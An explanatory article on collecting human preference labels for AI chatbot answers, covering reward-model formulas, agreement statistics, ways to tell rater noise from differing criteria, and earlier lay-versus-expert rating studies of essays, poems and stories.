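# Lay and expert raters of AI answers: different criteria or noise, and how to collect preference labels

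## How are people's ratings of AI answers collected and used?

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge the chatbots' answers, then use the judgments to train new models and rank existing ones. Usually, a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company stores the choice as a preference label, sometimes with a note that the win was narrow or that the two answers tied. Some of these people are lay raters, who have no training in the subject of the answer. Lay raters who get the work through an online platform are called crowd raters. Others are expert raters, who have professional training or experience in the subject. Lay and expert raters often pick different answers. How a company should respond depends on why they differ, which is hard to tell from the labels alone.

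### One label, from prompt to trained model

In an invented example, a user types, "I have a cold and a nasty cough. How long will the cough last?" A model writes two answers. Answer A says in three friendly sentences that the cough should clear up in about a week, that honey and warm drinks will soothe it, and that a doctor can help if it gets worse. Answer B is a dense paragraph explaining that a cough after a cold often lasts two or three weeks, that antibiotics rarely help, and that anyone with breathlessness, chest pain or bloody coughs should see a doctor at once. B is right about the duration and A is too optimistic, but the rater picks A.

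The form in which a rating is recorded depends on the interface. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on training language models, describes several designs. Anthropic's early research interface had an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allows ties. ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two replies side by side, and many products offer only a thumbs up or down. Almost every developer trains on pairs and loses most of this detail by reducing each pair to a chosen and a rejected answer. "A is slightly better" and "A is far better" usually become the same record.

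Raters also work from written instructions, which laboratories rarely publish. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that set the pattern for later ones, were pages long and explained how to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating the labels as ground truth, because people make these judgments under time pressure and within a culture, and two reasonable raters may disagree. A rater may also reward a confident answer that is wrong, which may be what happened with the cough question.

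The developer combines this label with many others to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the labelled pairs. If enough labels resemble the one above, the finished chatbot will lean towards short, reassuring answers about coughs and many other topics.

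### The Bradley–Terry formula

The link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives those answers, and exp(x) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and P is one half. As A's score rises further above B's, P approaches 1.

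Suppose the reward model, partway through training, scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. Then r_B − r_A is −0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and P, the predicted probability that a rater picks A, is 1/1.45, or about 0.69. Training compares this prediction with the label using a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. Our rater picked A, so the penalty is −ln(0.69), or about 0.37. If the rater had picked B, the penalty would have been −ln(0.31), or about 1.17, and the adjustment to the scores would have been more than twice as large. Over many thousands of labels, the scores settle at the values that make the total penalty smallest.

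P depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not measure medical quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the score as representing whatever aspects of the answer the rater happened to use.

The formula also has no term for the rater, so each answer gets a single score regardless of who judged it. Suppose ten people compare A and B, and seven choose A. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The gap is the same whether all ten people waver and would each pick A seven times out of ten, or seven would always pick A and the other three, all doctors, would always pick B. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the result of this kind of training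 as a model that reflects the preferences of a population. When a developer uses pooled labels, which combine labels from different groups without any record of who gave them, that population is whatever mix of people did the rating.

### Ranking models and checking automatic judges

Labels are also used outside training. Arena uses its visitors' votes to rank models publicly, and buyers and developers follow the ranking. According to Lambert's lecture, the company's annualised revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to businesses.

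Experts also rank models, but on a much smaller scale. In *ChatGPT generates more consistent, favorable COPD patient education than other AI models* (Hornick, 2026), two lung specialists scored AI answers written to teach patients about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They scored two versions of ChatGPT higher than Gemini and OpenEvidence. Two raters provide only weak evidence for a ranking, and patients, the intended readers, might have ranked the answers differently.

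Developers also use LLM judges, language models that rate answers in place of people because they are faster and cheaper. To validate a judge, a developer has it and a group of people rate the same pairs of answers, then counts how often their ratings match. This treats the human ratings as correct, so if they come from lay raters, a judge that reproduces their choices, including their mistakes, gets a perfect score. Human raters may also be helping to train their replacements. In September 2025, Slashdot, quoting Wired, reported that the contracting firm GlobalLogic seemed to be using its human raters to train a Google system that could rate responses automatically.

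### Percent agreement and kappa

For all of these uses, it matters how much raters agree. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and every pair has one long and one short answer.

| | Rater 2 picks long | Rater 2 picks short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks long | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Rater 1 picks short | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They made the same choice on 60 + 15 pairs, so percent agreement is 75%. That sounds respectable, but both raters like long answers, and two people with that habit would often coincide even if neither read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Rater 1 picks the long answer 75% of the time and rater 2 does so 70% of the time, so by chance they would both pick long on 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of pairs and both pick short on 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 60%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the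 most there could have been:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. These values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which can also be used with more than two raters, missing ratings and graded scales.

Kappa depends on how the analyst codes the choices. Suppose the analyst records "first answer" or "second answer" instead of "long" or "short", and the long answer came first in a random half of the pairs. Each rater now picks "first" about half the time, chance agreement drops to 50%, and the same choices give a kappa of about 0.5. Comparing kappas between two studies therefore needs some care.

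Neither number shows why raters disagree. Two raters with the same taste could have a kappa of 0.375 because they rated carelessly, and two careful raters could have the same kappa because their tastes differ. High agreement doesn't prove that raters are accurate either, since two raters who both wrongly believe that coughs last a week will agree on answer A.

### Who rates AI answers in 2026

Much of what the public knows about this work comes from leaks. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), one of two reports on OpenAI's contractors that the news site 404 Media published in September 2026, draws on internal documents. It describes hundreds of contractors who read real users' ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies, partly to make the chatbot less flattering. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review. A follow-up to the 404 Media story, *Hundreds of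 contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reports that Anthropic does this for users who opt in through a setting, and that Google's Gemini carries a notice that people review some saved chats. Because users ask about so many subjects, reviewers will be lay raters for much of what they read, whatever degree they hold.

The second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), concerns OpenAI projects that can include more than ten thousand contractors. The rules forbid contractors to use AI in their work, and some have been fired for using it. Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. This admission establishes that some labels reflect no judgment of the answers and some reflect the opposite of the rater's judgment,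 but one person's account can't show how common this is.

Product users also supply labels when they rate an answer thumbs up or thumbs down, or choose between answers shown side by side. They know better than any contractor what they wanted from the question. But they tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice a wrong answer.

Professionals are the third source of labels, and the one the industry has been spending on. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), the Chinese version of a feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, reports that firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI had hired thousands of workers to write and score chatbot replies. Chatbots trained on those scores became good at sounding clever but stayed too unreliable for much real work. AI companies then began paying professionals to define a good answer in writing. Some write rubrics, which are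 lists of scoring criteria, often with points. Others grade the rubrics, judge answers against them, or write the ideal answer. Mercor, which recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week.

Mercor's recruits include doctors and lawyers, according to Axios' *New gig alert* (2025). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for specialists on such platforms. Even with good pay, specialists can face time pressure. One retail specialist in the Verge feature began asking chatbots for help after the time allowed for each task fell from eight hours to three and a half.

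A professional background does not make someone an expert rater on every task. According to Slashdot, Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, but many were writers and teachers, and a doctorate in history does not help someone judge a medical answer about coughs. A journalist in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, who checks AI-generated videos for visual errors and unsuitable content, said, "I feel like I’m not using journalism skills at all." Expertise is specific to a subject, so a dataset advertised as having expert labels should state what the experts were judging.

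### Three ways to disagree with a doctor

Return to the cough, and suppose that a doctor compares the same two answers and picks B. Why did the lay rater pick A?

In this simplified example, each rater scores each answer out of ten on two criteria, accuracy and clarity. A criterion's weight is how much it counts in the overall judgment, and the two weights add up to 1. Everyone gives answer A nine for clarity and answer B five. The other numbers are invented to show three ways the same label can arise.

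| Rater | Accuracy marks (A, B) | Weight on accuracy | Overall (A, B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4, 9 | 0.7 | 5.5, 7.8 | B |
| Lay rater, noise | 4, 9 | 0.7 | 5.5, 7.8 | A, by a slip |
| Lay rater, cannot check | 8, 8 | 0.7 | 8.3, 7.1 | A |
| Lay rater, other weights | 4, 9 | 0.3 | 7.5, 6.2 | A |

Noise is variation in ratings that would change if the same person judged the same pair of answers again. This lay rater notices the same things as the doctor and wants the same things from an answer, but clicks the wrong one at the end of a long shift. The next day, the rater would probably choose the other answer, B.

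Checking ability is a rater's ability to tell whether an answer meets a criterion. Here the lay rater cares about accuracy as much as the doctor does but doesn't know how long coughs last. Both answers seem equally accurate to the lay rater, who picks A because it is clearer. The rater would pick A again tomorrow, but may well switch to B after learning that a week is too short.

If the two raters weigh criteria differently, the lay rater knows that A is too optimistic and still prefers it, because a wrong guess about the duration seems a small fault in an answer that is short and kind and gives them something to do tonight. The doctor thinks about the patient who comes back on day eight asking for antibiotics, or who never learns the warning signs. More medical information would not change this lay rater's preference, because they already have it.

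A single label cannot show which of these happened, because all three lay raters give the same label. Separating the causes takes repeated ratings and statistical tests over many labels. The causes can also combine. For example, a lay rater who half suspects answer A might score accuracy at six for A and eight for B, and give accuracy a weight of 0.6. A then wins by 7.2 to 6.8. B would win if this rater had the doctor's knowledge, or if they only raised the weight to the doctor's 0.7. Because either change would remove the disagreement, there is no single right way to divide it between checking ability and weights.

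## How can different criteria be told apart from noise?

When a doctor and a lay rater pick different answers, researchers need to measure more than the two choices to find out why. They might ask each rater to choose again a week later, or to judge the accuracy of each answer separately. A simple model of a rating shows what each measurement can reveal.

### A model of one rating

In the cough example, each rater's overall mark was a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity. Adding leniency and random error gives a more general model, in which the score that rater i gives answer j is

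score_ij = leniency_i + (w_i1 × p_ij1) + (w_i2 × p_ij2) + … + error_ij

If the first criterion is accuracy, for example, p_ij1 is how accurate the rater thinks the answer is, and w_i1 is the weight this rater gives to accuracy. Each further criterion adds a term of the same kind. Leniency is how generously the rater marks in general.

The error term represents noise. A rater's ability to check answers affects p. The lay rater who didn't know how long coughs last perceived both answers as equally accurate, while the doctor perceived a large difference. Raters who use different criteria have different values of w, which is zero for any criterion a rater ignores. Leniency cancels out when a rater chooses between two answers, because it adds the same amount to both.

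When raters score answers one at a time, differences in leniency can make it hard to tell how much they agree. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), an analysis of tests of emotional writing by AI systems, three raters gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Their scores had a weak positive correlation of about 0.17, but Krippendorff's alpha, which unlike correlation counts differences in leniency as disagreement, was 0.014, close to chance. Raters also differ in how much of the scale they use. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that the share of scores at the very top or bottom of the scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another, and that raters agreed more when they compared pairs. Lay and expert scores may therefore differ partly because the two groups use the scale differently, and comparing their choices or rankings removes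 much of that problem.

Real raters may not add up criteria. A doctor might reject an answer for one dangerous sentence, however clear the rest is. The model is still useful for seeing which disagreements a test can detect.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to measure noise is to show raters a pair of answers they have already judged, after a delay and in the opposite order. If their weights and perceptions have stayed the same, any change in their choice comes from error.

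Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of ordinary preference labels can replace this test if each anonymous rater makes only one forced choice. Like the seven-to-three split over the cough answers, such labels can come from a population in which everyone wavers or from one in which everyone has a fixed preference. If 70% of choices go to A, two random people disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, whether each person picks A 70% of the time or 70% of people always pick A.

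Repeat ratings from the same people distinguish the two populations. Waverers contradict their earlier choice with probability 0.42, while people with fixed preferences never do. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement can be measured by subtracting the rate at which people disagree with themselves from the rate at which different people disagree. The result is zero for the waverers and 0.42 for the people with fixed preferences. A company could collect single labels for most of its data and repeat ratings for a small part.

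Some raters may have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. Their repeat ratings look just like those of raters who waver, but a form that lets raters abstain or declare a tie would reveal them. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, so we don't yet know how common each kind of disagreement is among real raters.

The few repeat tests on real raters suggest that noise is substantial. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people each scored 60 images a second time. Their second scores correlated with their first at 0.788, and different people's scores correlated at about 0.67. If we read these figures roughly as shares of variation, 21% was noise, 12% was lasting differences between individuals, and the rest was shared by the raters. Noise would then account for nearly two thirds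 of the disagreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and gave the same overall rating on 16 of 24 repeats. Raters in these studies didn't judge which answer was better, and they may be more or less consistent when they do.

Raters who remember their earlier choice may repeat it, which can spoil the test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

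*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes a way to check a rater's consistency without asking them to judge the same pair twice. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Under the model above, a rater with fixed weights and perceptions can break this rule only through error. The proposal is theoretical, and people who notice different things in different pairs could break the rule without being careless.

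### Answers invented on the spot

The model so far assumes that raters have weights before anyone asks them a question, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they often don't. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that when people were asked the same political question at different times, their answers often barely correlated. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

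Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. In one exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. One rater saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100, which is hard to explain as a preference. A rater also gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suspect that the rater saw the reply as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other, which in the model's terms would mean that the weights changed between ratings. A repeat test would count this as noise, but telling the rater to concentrate harder might not remove it.

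The researchers judged that, of 44 such cases, 25 involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference made up at the time. They picked only cases where the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, so these numbers can't show how often raters invent answers.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the researchers found that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. These changes may not reflect noise, because the measure of inconsistency did not use repeat ratings. For each rater, the researchers compared the spread of scores within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random sets of the same rater's scores. They called raters with a relatively large spread within themes inconsistent. A careful rater who gave a mild question about self-harm a 10 and a graphic one a 95 could easily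 end up in that group.

The researchers also split raters at the median for consistency, so excluding the inconsistent ones removed half of all raters. In simulated panels of five, the majority vote changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. The more consistent half also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. These differences could arise because the two halves apply different standards. The 18.6% is good evidence that safety labels depend on who does the rating, but weak evidence about how much of those labels is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

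They also point out that two raters can each pass every repeat test for consistency and still keep disagreeing with each other, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

### Averaging more raters

Random errors partly cancel when researchers average several people's ratings. How fast they cancel depends on the reliability of a single rater, the share of variation in ratings that would recur with another comparable rater. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

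R_k = k × R_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R_1)

Suppose crowd raters and experts score the same set of answers, and single-rater reliability is 0.10 for the crowd and 0.50 for the experts. The average of 16 crowd raters then has a reliability of 1.6/2.5 = 0.64, and the average of four experts 2/2.5 = 0.80.

Now suppose that the two averages correlate at 0.36. Some noise remains in both, and it drags the correlation towards zero. If the groups had identical standards, we would expect a correlation of √(0.64 × 0.80), or about 0.72. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives an estimate of what it would be without noise, a step that statisticians call the correction for attenuation:

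0.36 / √(0.64 × 0.80) ≈ 0.50

If noise alone explained the disagreement, the corrected correlation would be close to 1. It is 0.50, so even with noise removed, one group's ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's. Hiring more crowd raters would improve agreement with the experts a little and then level off, as the table shows for a panel of four experts.

| Crowd raters | Reliability of their average | Correlation with experts if noise were the only cause | Correlation in this example |
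|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The conclusion depends on the reliability estimates, which can be imprecise when a study covers few answers. In this case there is room for error, because noise would explain the whole gap only if the reliability of a single crowd rater were about 0.012, far below 0.10.

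A crowd of attentive people with very different tastes could have the same reliability of 0.10 as a crowd with similar tastes whose members often click at random. Averaging removes individual taste along with error, and the formula counts both as unreliability. Repeat ratings would tell the two crowds apart, because the attentive people would agree with their own earlier ratings. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers the word "variation" to "disagreement" because several answers may be acceptable, in which case nobody has made a mistake.

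Taking a majority vote has a similar effect. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give the example of an item that 60% of people would label positive. An automatic system that always answers "positive" agrees with 60% of people, but its agreement with the majority vote approaches 100% as the panel grows. Where there is no single correct answer, they recommend scoring the system against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

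### Agreement within groups and between them

Another common test compares agreement among lay raters, agreement among experts, and agreement between the two groups. If the groups use different criteria, agreement between them should be lower than agreement within them. But the comparison can mislead when one group's ratings are noisier.

In the invented example, a single crowd rater has a reliability of 0.10, so two crowd raters correlate at 0.10. One crowd rater and one expert correlate at 0.50 × √(0.10 × 0.50), or about 0.11. With identical standards, that correlation would be 0.22, because experts are less noisy and therefore easier to agree with. The actual correlation is half that, just as it was for the averages. A researcher who compared only 0.11 with 0.10 would see that crowd raters agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, and would wrongly conclude that there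 is no gap to explain.

The same caution applies to differences between individual raters. The three raters in *Two Emojis of Difference* scored eight AI systems on 290 items. When the analysts treated the raters' disagreements as random, the systems clearly differed in quality. When they allowed each rater to have favorite systems, the differences between systems were no longer statistically significant (p = 0.76). The raters had favored different systems across hundreds of items, which random error would be very unlikely to produce. Three people are too few to show what a wider population would prefer.

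Resnick and colleagues offer a more intuitive way to express such comparisons, called rater equivalence, which they developed for automatic classifiers. Researchers measure how well a classifier predicts a human rater's label, then how well panels of one, two, three or more other people predict it. The classifier's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that does at least as well, or infinite if even very large panels do worse.

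The same calculation works with an expert in the classifier's place. In the invented example, one expert correlates with another at 0.50. If noise were the only cause of the gap, nine crowd raters would be enough to match this, because their average would have a reliability of 0.50. But with a corrected correlation of 0.50, even an unlimited crowd would correlate with an expert at only about 0.35, so no number of these crowd raters can replace one expert. A company deciding whom to hire would probably find this easier to act on than a corrected correlation.

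High agreement within a group is also ambiguous, because people can share a mistake. Resnick and colleagues describe human labels that are right on 90 of 100 items. A perfect classifier would match 90 of those labels, but so would one that copied all ten human errors and made ten more of its own, even though it would be right on only 80 items. If most lay raters share the mistaken belief about coughs, averaging more of their ratings will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

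### Fitting each rater's weights

The correction for attenuation can show that two groups have a lasting difference, but not whether they perceive different things (p) or want different things (w), because both lower the correlation in the same way. To separate the two, researchers need information about the answers. They can describe each answer by its properties, such as length, accuracy and warmth, and then calculate which weights on those properties best predict a rater's choices.

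In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) told different criteria apart from noise in LLM judges. They had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 properties, and fitted a set of weights to each model's choices. To check that the weights weren't just noise, they fitted them separately on two halves of the data for each of 19 models and applied the Spearman–Brown formula. The reliability of the weights was at least 0.91 for each of these models, while the weights of different models correlated at only 0.61 on average. So the models weighted the properties differently, and did so consistently. One Gemma model from Google, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

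People rarely rate tens of thousands of pairs. When Cao and colleagues fitted weights within single datasets, some with fewer than a thousand pairs, the weights from the two halves of a dataset sometimes correlated at only about 0.2. Properties also tend to occur together, so if longer answers are usually more complete, a preference for completeness may be mistaken for a preference for length. The method can still work with human raters, and researchers have used it to compare readers of fiction.

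If researchers use a doctor's marks to measure accuracy, they can't tell a lay rater who cares a great deal about accuracy but can't judge it from one who knows which answer is accurate but doesn't care. Both will choose answers more or less independently of the doctor's marks, so the fitted weight on accuracy will be close to zero for both. Fitting the weights to each rater's own marks for accuracy avoids this confusion, but requires collecting those marks from the raters.

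### Asking about one property at a time

If two raters perceive the same properties in a pair of answers but prefer different ones, the natural explanation is that they weight those properties differently. Cao and colleagues tested this with seven people and 23 pairs of answers. In one case, a user announced that "yes" now meant "no" and "no" meant "yes", and asked if the model understood. Answer A cheerfully agreed in a few short sentences. Answer B explained what the words usually mean, warned that swapping them could cause confusion, and said it would follow the new rule only in a specific context or game. All seven found A more direct and B more qualified (hedged with conditions), but four preferred A, two preferred B and one did not choose.

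The seven saw the same two differences, so they probably disagreed about how much directness and qualification mattered. But they may have differed on a property that nobody asked about. For example, some of them may have noticed that answer A began with "Yes", which meant no under the new rule. Also, nobody made the overall choice a second time, so a vote or two could be noise.

The other cases looked similar. On the 21 pairs that the researchers chose because LLM judges disagreed about them, two people agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time and on a given property 92.8% of the time. Because the researchers selected the pairs, these figures can't show how common the pattern is. The questions also left out some important properties. For one pair about care after a tooth extraction, all seven people agreed that answer A was more specific, but the researchers didn't ask them whether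 its advice was correct.

The order of the questions may matter too. These raters made their overall choice first, so they may have described the properties in a way that justified it. Asking about the properties first avoids that, but may lead raters to weigh some they would otherwise have ignored. Giving each order to half of the raters would be safer.

Researchers who compare agreement on property judgments with agreement on overall choices should repeat both equally often. In the larger experiment with LLM judges, Cao and colleagues counted a property judgment only if the model repeated it with the answers in the opposite order, but they asked for each overall choice only once. On the pairs used for this comparison, the models agreed on 90.7% of property judgments and 77.1% of overall choices. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading of both, the figures were 76.5% and 76.7%, so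 the original gap is not good evidence that the models perceived much the same things but weighed them differently.

Agreement also varied widely between properties. When two LLM judges picked different winners, they still agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A high average can therefore hide disagreement about facts, which lay raters are most likely to have trouble checking.

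### Coding the reasons raters give

Researchers can also ask raters to explain their choices. Two people then independently sort the explanations into categories, such as accuracy, length or tone, and an agreement statistic shows whether the categories are clear enough to use. Researchers have applied this method to lay and expert raters' reasons for preferring an answer. If experts mention missing warnings and lay raters mention friendliness, that suggests different criteria.

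A quicker version gives raters a fixed list of reasons. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters marked their preferred answer as more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or better in some other way. The researchers expected raters who gave the same reason to agree more often on which answer was better, but the relationship fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). "More helpful" may be too broad to separate raters with different priorities.

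The same researchers recorded how people read, which was more informative. Raters who reread the text agreed with one another more often. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. That fits the model, in which a small error can change the choice when the weighted sums for two answers are nearly equal.

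People don't always know why they prefer something. A rater drawn to long answers may sincerely write "more accurate" every time, so written reasons are most useful when researchers can compare them with the facts. If a lay rater picks the wrong answer about coughs and writes "this one gets the duration right", the rater cares about accuracy but couldn't check it, which a correlation between panels wouldn't show.

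## What did lay and expert ratings show before AI answers?

Lay and expert raters disagreed long before chatbots existed. Researchers have compared their judgments of student essays, poems, films, photographs and the dangers of modern technology. Some of these studies report enough figures to estimate how much of the gap between the two groups was noise. In a comparison of poets and students, noise accounted for almost none of the gap.

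### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

Around 1960, the Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that designs exams, wanted to find out why people who graded college admission essays disagreed, so that it could get them to agree more often. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers. Some readers taught college English, and the others were social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, or business executives. The researchers deliberately let each reader grade by their own standards.

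The scale had nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31.

More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or from individual readers' private taste. Diederich and colleagues report these two as a single share. To separate them, they would have needed readers to grade some papers twice. The rest of the variation included substantial agreement about which papers were good and systematic differences between groups of readers. To find the groups, the researchers used factor analysis, which starts from the correlation between every pair of readers (1,378 pairs here) and looks for sets of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found five sets and called them "schools of thought".

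Haswell's (2014) essay on Diederich's career, *Paul B. Diederich?*, lists the five qualities that the analysis identified: ideas, organisation, wording, mechanics (grammar, spelling and punctuation) and "flavor", roughly the personality of the writing. If a student makes a fresh argument in badly spelled sentences, a reader who cares most about ideas might give the paper an eight, while a reader who cares most about mechanics might give it a three. Both might give the same scores again next week. In the rating model, these two readers have different weights.

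A reader's profession seems to have been a poor guide to what that reader valued. The correlations give little support for assigning each school to a profession, with lawyers stressing organisation and editors stressing wording. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. Part of the reason may be that the English teachers graded more steadily, since a less noisy rater is easier to agree with. But if each profession had brought strong criteria of its own, lawyers would probably still have agreed best with other lawyers.

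Averaging the grades from a large panel would have hidden these differences among readers. If readers correlate at about 0.31, the average of 53 readers' grades has a reliability of 0.96 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so a second panel recruited the same way would produce almost the same averages. The badly spelled paper with the fresh argument would get a middling grade both times, even if hardly any reader thought it was a middling paper.

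Some later scholars of writing assessment, including Haswell in earlier work, criticised the study for reducing the many things readers respond to to five labels. The criticism is partly fair, because factor analysis always compresses data and another analyst might have kept four factors or seven. Haswell partly defends Diederich, who turned the factors into a scoring scale with eight weighted criteria. Diederich meant the scale to give teachers a shared vocabulary for discussing their disagreements, but others later used it to give papers a single score.

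### Poems and short stories

Diederich's readers were all distinguished in their fields and probably wrote a lot at work, so even the executives were not typical lay raters. Research on creativity offers a sharper contrast between lay and expert raters. Psychologists often use the consensual assessment technique to measure how creative a poem or collage is. They ask a panel of experts to rate it independently, without any criteria or training, and average the scores. Experts are expensive and hard to recruit, so some researchers began to use students instead.

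For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues asked 205 college students to spend ten minutes writing a science-fiction haiku, and showed them examples such as "on blackhole's edge / indecision / drifts me in". Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity. The poets' average scores correlated with the students' at only 0.216.

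The paper gives the reliability of each panel's average as coefficient alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It was 0.832 for the poets and 0.935 for the students. The correction for attenuation then gives

0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) ≈ 0.24

Correcting for noise hardly changes the correlation. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on about 200 poems, but even with a generous margin of error, the corrected correlation is between about 0.1 and 0.4. The students shared a standard that was only weakly related to the poets'.

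Kaufman and colleagues also stress that students were inconsistent, since a panel of ten would have had a reliability of only 0.575. That is a good reason to use a larger panel, but it doesn't explain the gap, because averaging the ratings of all 106 students removed most of the inconsistency. The paper also reports that students gave much higher scores than poets. That difference is best ignored, because the paper lists an average student score of 6.88 for one poem on a scale that was supposed to end at 6. The students may have used a longer scale, which would invalidate a comparison of averages but not a correlation.

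The same researchers got a very different result with fiction. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009), college students had ten minutes to write a short story called either "2305" or "Execution". Ten published writers and 106 students rated 203 of the stories, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.709. The table compares the two studies. Its single-rater figures come from applying the Spearman–Brown formula in reverse.

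| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one student | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Reliability of one expert | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Reliability of the student panel | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| Reliability of the expert panel | 0.832 | 0.924 |
| Correlation between the panels | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Correlation corrected for noise | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The students' ratings matched the experts' much more closely for stories than for poems, even though individual students were, if anything, slightly noisier when rating stories. So general carelessness among the students doesn't explain the poor match on poems.

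Rater equivalence measures how many raters of one kind could stand in for a rater of another kind. For stories, two writers' ratings correlate at about 0.55. By the same arithmetic, the average rating of all 106 students would also correlate with a single writer's ratings at about 0.55, so the whole student panel was worth roughly one writer. For poems, two poets' ratings correlate at 0.33, while the student average would correlate with a single poet's ratings at only about 0.14. That average is already reliable, so adding students would barely raise the correlation, and no number of such students could replace a poet.

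We can't tell from the study what the students were rewarding in the poems, because the raters didn't have to explain their scores. The poets may have seen an image many times before, while the students were seeing it for the first time. Both groups might then value originality equally, with only the poets able to check for it. Or the students may have recognized a stale image and liked it anyway. They may also have shared a shortcut, such as favoring poems that told a clear story, because they were rating over 200 poems for course credit.

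The method also assumes that the experts are right, because it defines creativity in poetry as whatever expert judges agree on. A different standard shared by 106 students therefore counts as a failure to measure creativity, however consistent it is. Kaufman and colleagues concede that such ratings could still be useful. A film studio that wants to predict ticket sales, for example, might learn more from lay raters than from critics.

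### Raters between lay and expert

Creativity researchers use the term quasi-experts for people who are neither complete outsiders nor recognised experts. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Baer, Cropley and Reiter-Palmon (2013) recruited 41 of them to rate the same short stories. Nine were working English teachers, 20 were training to teach elementary school or English, and 12 were students who helped with creativity research. Their average ratings correlated with the professional writers' at 0.89, or about 0.94 after correcting for noise, so the two groups were applying nearly the same standard.

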